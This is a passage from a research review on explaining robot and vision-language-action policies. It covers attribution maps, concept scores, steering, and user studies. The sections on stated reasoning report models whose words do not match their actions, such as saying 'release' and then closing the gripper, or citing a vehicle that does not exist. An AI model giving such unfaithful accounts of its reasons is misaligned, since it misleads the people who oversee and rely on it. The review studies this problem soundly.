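where xᵢ is the output of unit i and wᵢⱼ⁺ is the strength of its connection to unit j, or zero if the connection is negative. The researchers adjusted the rule for negative inputs and commands, and gave more weight to joints that moved the gripper further.

The results look sensible in some respects. The image mattered most at the start of a run, when the robot had to locate the target, and the joint positions mattered more as the arm approached it. When the researchers moved the target during a run, the relevance of the joint positions dropped suddenly and the relevance of the image rose.

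But the maps also highlighted places that had nothing to do with the task, such as a spot on the desk. In a door-opening task, these places scored higher than anything else in the image, but the robot still opened the door. Either the policy relied on irrelevant features that happened to be harmless, or the maps were wrong. There is no known correct answer to compare the maps with, so Kim and Choi used three attribution methods, which gave broadly similar results but could still share an error. The policies learned from computed trajectories, not human demonstrations, but the same problem would arise with a clone.

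Even a correct map is easy to misread. Suppose a command equals 2 × (cup position) + 3 × (lamp position), and both positions are 1. The lamp then receives 60% of the relevance. If the lamp never moves, it adds the same amount to every command and can't explain why the robot acted differently in two runs. But moving the lamp would change the command, so the engineer can use the map to choose a useful experiment.

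### Scores for human concepts

A heat map may highlight a car without showing whether its colour or its model mattered. *Trustworthy Conceptual Explanations for Neural Networks in Robot Decision-Making* (Sagar, Taparia and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by scoring concepts that people can name. To score "dark", an engineer collects images of dark and light objects and records the network's internal activity for each. A classifier then finds directions in that activity that separate the two sets. The score is the share of test images for which shifting the activity slightly towards "dark" would strengthen the action. Several directions may separate the sets, so the method samples many and reports the average score with its uncertainty.

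The researchers trained a small wheeled robot to avoid an orange box. They showed the training images to 20 engineering students and asked what the network should have learned. Many thought it would distinguish orange from other colours, but the scores indicated that it had mainly learned to distinguish dark objects from light ones. Changing the brightness of the box altered the network's confidence, which supported this result. When the researchers trained only the network's last layer, orange became more important.

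They also scored a cloned policy that lifted a cube. For upward movements, information about the object scored 0.98 ± 0.10, while the gripper's opening scored 0.39 ± 0.48. The second score is almost uninformative because the individual checks varied about as much as they could. A set of zeros and ones with an average of 0.39 has a standard deviation of 0.49.

The method can test only concepts that someone has thought of and can illustrate with examples, so it would miss the phone call that caused the robot's pause.

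### Internal features of VLAs

Engineers can also change a model's internal features while it runs. In the simplest case, they add a vector v to the features h:

h′ = h + αv,

where α sets the strength of the change. If the arm moves faster whenever α increases, v affects its speed. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, used internal changes to alter the behaviour of OpenVLA in simulation and π0 on a real robot, without retraining either model. According to *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), this kind of steering can affect speed and height, while simple classifiers can also read spatial relationships between objects from a VLA's features. Steering is stronger evidence of a cause, because a model can contain information that it doesn't act on.

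Another technique, activation patching, copies a model's internal activity from one run into another. If an engineer copies one layer's activity from a run with the instruction "lift the cup" into a run with "lift the bowl", and the robot then reaches for the cup, that layer carries information about which object to lift. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) uses patching to study how π0.5 and another VLA, GR00T N1.7, respond to changes in wording. It also cites a study of five VLAs in which averaging activity across input positions destroyed information needed for actions, even though the usual measure of reconstruction quality was high.

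Internal features often explain an action without explaining what caused the features themselves. For example, "the arm moved slowly because its speed feature was low" doesn't explain why the feature was low. The cause may be in the scene or in the training data, as with the π0.5 feature that led researchers to recordings of people recovering from failed grasps.

Designers can also build readable parts into a policy. In *Interpretable Robotic Manipulation from Language*, Zheng, Zhou and Chen (2024) trained a cloned policy with two levels. The upper level turns the instruction and images into a skill code from a limited set, and the lower level produces the action. An engineer can see which code was active and which words usually accompany it. However, the lower level also receives the instruction and images, so its actions might not depend on the code. Swapping the code and checking whether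 the robot acts differently would test this.

### Reasons stated in words

Some VLAs output a few sentences before each action, such as "The gripper is above the cup. Grasp the cup." These sentences can mention a goal, so they could justify the action as well as explain it. A person could also read and correct them before the robot moves.

Developers usually begin by training these models on demonstrations with added text. *Do What You Say* (2025) gives the loss as a weighted sum:

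L = λ₁ × (loss on the text) + λ₂ × (loss on the actions).

A model can make both losses small by predicting the text and the action separately from the camera image. The text would then fit the action without having influenced it. *DeepThinkVLA* (2025), which introduced a VLA of that name, points out that supervised training alone can't guarantee that the text influences the action, however good the data. In the cup example, an annotator watching the silent recording might explain the pause as "wait for the coffee to settle". The robot could learn to pause and to output this reason, although the recorded pause was really caused by a phone call.

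The best test is to change the text and see whether the action changes to match. Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026) did this in *When Reasoning Helps Action*, testing DeepThinkVLA on simulated household tasks with the same 100 starting situations for each version of the text.

| Text before the action | Success rate | Gripper commands that differed from the original run |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 86% | – |
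| Corrected | 89% | 19.1% |
| Opposite action, such as "release" for "grasp" | 91% | 18.8% |
| Gibberish | 90% | 22.2% |
| None | 91% | 18.6% |

The differences in success are small enough to be due to chance. The text affected the gripper, but its meaning seems to have mattered little, since reversing the stated action changed no more commands than gibberish did.

In a larger set of ordinary runs, the gripper's movement matched only 9.0% of the model's stated intentions to grasp or release. It moved the opposite way after 14.9% and didn't move noticeably after the rest. Some of the cases without movement may be harmless, because a robot that is still approaching a cup can't grasp it within the next ten steps, but closing the gripper after a stated intention to release is less likely to be harmless.

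Karnik and colleagues got a different result with Alpamayo 1.5, a driving model. In one case, the car was approaching a yellow left-turn arrow, but the model's stated reason for accelerating was the green light for traffic going straight on. When the researchers replaced this text with text about the yellow arrow, the model planned to slow towards a stop. They also built a program that steers the text towards correct statements as the model generates it. In the 300 simulated drives where the original model had strayed furthest from the reference route, the program reduced the collision rate from 15.3% to 10.7%. Across all 888 drives, the rate fell from 16.2% to 15.3%, a difference that could be due to chance.

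DeepThinkVLA's text can matter more when the model has no other source for the goal. In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) tested the model on ten tasks that shared one scene, so the image couldn't reveal the goal. When the instructions named the wrong object, success fell from 97.3% to 11.5%. Supplying the text that the model would have produced from the correct instruction raised success to 59.3%. In Karnik and colleagues' test, the instruction was correct. The text may therefore help the model choose an object but have little effect on when the gripper closes.

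In *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) replaced a model's reasoning with an incorrect version, and its score for navigation decisions fell from 72.14% to 11.84%. They then trained models to choose the action first and explain it afterwards, which improved performance in driving and robot manipulation. But an explanation produced after the decision can't have caused it, so developers may have to choose between the best performance and a stated reason that influences the action.

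It is easier to measure whether a model's words match its actions than whether the words influence the actions. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, trained a driving model to keep its description of the scene, its justification, its decision and its path consistent. On drives in Germany, 61.4% of its outputs were fully consistent, compared with 43.4% for a model trained only for accurate paths, but its path error was about 4% larger than that model's. The researchers stress that a model can be fully consistent and still compute its actions without using the text.

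They also added hazards, such as a falling cyclist, to 66 driving scenes. The new model's words and path were both appropriate, and properly connected to each other, in 7.6% of scenes (roughly five), against 4.6% (roughly three) for Alpamayo 1.5. The comparison is weak with so few scenes, but both rates are clearly low. In one scene, Alpamayo's stated plan was to yield to a cyclist, but its path involved steering without slowing down.

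A reason can also influence the action and still be false. In one of Karnik and colleagues' scenes, Alpamayo's reason for moving left was a stopped vehicle that didn't exist. Such a reason might explain the movement without justifying it.

### What people learned in user studies

An accurate explanation may still fail to help people. Researchers often test this by asking participants to predict what the robot will do.

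In *Demonstration Based Explainable AI for Learning from Demonstration Methods* (Gu, Croft and Kulić, 2024), 26 university staff and students taught a simulated robot to reach goals on a grid. They gave demonstrations in sets of five. After each set, one group watched five runs of the learned policy, with successes and failures in about the same proportion as in a larger sample of its runs. The other group saw such runs only at the end.

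Everyone who watched runs during teaching got the robot to reach a goal from every starting square, but four people in the other group never did. The group that watched runs also predicted the robot better after their last demonstrations, averaging 4.0 correct actions out of 5 compared with 3.3, and 4.8 correct destinations compared with 3.9. One participant in the other group gave up because the performance figure had stopped changing, while one who watched runs realised that the robot needed demonstrations from another side. The groups didn't differ significantly in how well they thought they understood the robot, so a questionnaire alone would not have shown the benefit.

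In *What Would I Do If...?*, Love, Andriella and Alenyà studied passers-by in the entrance hall of a university building. A robot used hand-written rules to decide whom to greet, and 92 people then answered one question each about what the robot would do in a slightly different situation. A correct answer scored 1, "I don't know" scored 0 and a wrong answer scored −1.

| Information about the robot's decision | Participants | Average score |
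|---|---|---|
| Description only | 30 | 0.06 |
| Description and reason | 31 | 0.23 |
| Description, reason and what the robot would otherwise have done | 31 | 0.03 |

The researchers found that a reason helped and that adding the counterfactual statement removed the benefit. They suggest that the extra sentence overloaded people or gave them a false idea of the robot's preferences. Both results need repeating, because the spread of the scores implies a standard error of about 0.23 for the difference between two groups, which is larger than either difference in the averages.

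Seeing a robot only in familiar situations can mislead people. Frost, Watkins and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories*, showed online participants ten videos of a simulated agent that moved between rooms. The participants then chose which of three continuations the agent would produce from an unfamiliar starting place, where it usually failed. Those who had watched ordinary runs were right only 4% of the time, far below the 33.3% expected from guessing. Some seem to have assumed that an agent that does well in one place does well everywhere. Those who had watched runs from more varied places were right 36.4% of the time, barely better than guessing. Each group had only ten people, so the exact figures are uncertain. In a second task, participants predicted whether the agent would succeed, and the type of video made no significant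 difference.

### Showing people the training demonstrations

Nobody seems to have tested whether people understand a robot better after seeing the training demonstrations behind one of its actions. This gap can be easy to miss because "demonstrations" has a second meaning. In the title of Gu and colleagues' paper, and in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026), it refers to runs of the robot's own policy that people watch as explanations.

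Liu and colleagues' chest X-ray study is related because participants used training images to make their own diagnoses, but they weren't trying to predict or correct a robot. Sagar and colleagues' survey gives reason for caution, because students who saw the training images for the obstacle-avoiding robot often guessed the wrong feature. The survey was about the whole training set, though, not examples chosen to explain one action.

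Supporting demonstrations probably share the danger of showing only familiar situations, because they come from places that somebody has already taught. Most demonstrations also show a person succeeding, so they may make a robot look more capable than it is. Gu and colleagues describe an earlier study by Sena and Howard in which showing people a robot's runs improved their teaching only when the runs revealed how well the policy generalised. Runs from places that people had already taught didn't significantly help.

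Showing one or two demonstrations also seems more sensible than showing dozens, because the extra information may have had an effect in Love and colleagues' study. Researchers should measure predictions as well as satisfaction, because Gu and colleagues' participants improved without noticing.

The benefit of watching the robot's own runs doesn't carry over so easily to watching demonstrations. A run is a sample of the behaviour people have to predict, whereas a demonstration shows what a person did. If the policy departs from the demonstration, watching the demonstration could make predictions worse. Also, none of the three studies used a cloned policy. Their robots or agents learned a reward, followed written rules or learned by reinforcement.

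Researchers could directly test what people learn from demonstrations by showing one group the most influential ones, a second group random ones and a third group the robot's own runs. All three groups would then predict the robot's actions in new situations, including some where it departs from the demonstrations. If random demonstrations helped as much as influential ones, people would be learning about the task in general rather than about what caused the robot's action.

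### What different people need

A teacher mainly needs to know what to demonstrate next. The robot could show its failures or name the feature it has misunderstood. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) compares these two options using a real arm. For either, it helps to keep a list of the starting positions that each demonstration covers, with the date and the teacher's name. A teacher who sees that every demonstration begins on the left can add some that begin on the right. Teachers can also recognise their own recordings and remember things the camera missed, such as a phone call.

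An engineer who needs to find a fault and test a repair needs more detailed records. These include the observations and actions at their original rate, any cut or altered frames, and the exact set of demonstrations used for each version of the policy. Computing influence scores also requires the trained parameters, and a retraining test requires the training settings. For a retrieval policy, the log should contain the cited moments, their weights and the size of any correction.

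A bystander has less time and a simpler question, such as whether the robot will move towards them. A short statement about its next movement is likely to be more useful than a demonstration recorded in somebody else's kitchen, which could also invade that person's privacy. The bystander doesn't need access to the demonstrations, but the operator needs a summary of the situations in them to answer questions such as whether the robot has ever worked near children.

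None of these user studies involved accident investigators, who have to reconstruct a single event, possibly with an operator who would prefer a different conclusion. Investigators need the observations and commands from the accident, the exact version of the policy, any random numbers it drew, and an unaltered copy of the training set, including any recordings since removed. If an arm stopped halfway to a shelf and somebody walked into it, a cleaned dataset might no longer contain the demonstration with the thirty-second pause that could explain the stop.

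A company could delete its demonstrations long before an accident. Keeping them makes an investigation possible but may conflict with a demonstrator's wish to withdraw a recording. One compromise would be to keep a sealed copy with restricted access. The archive should also include any notes the demonstrators made, since these may be the only record of something like the phone call.
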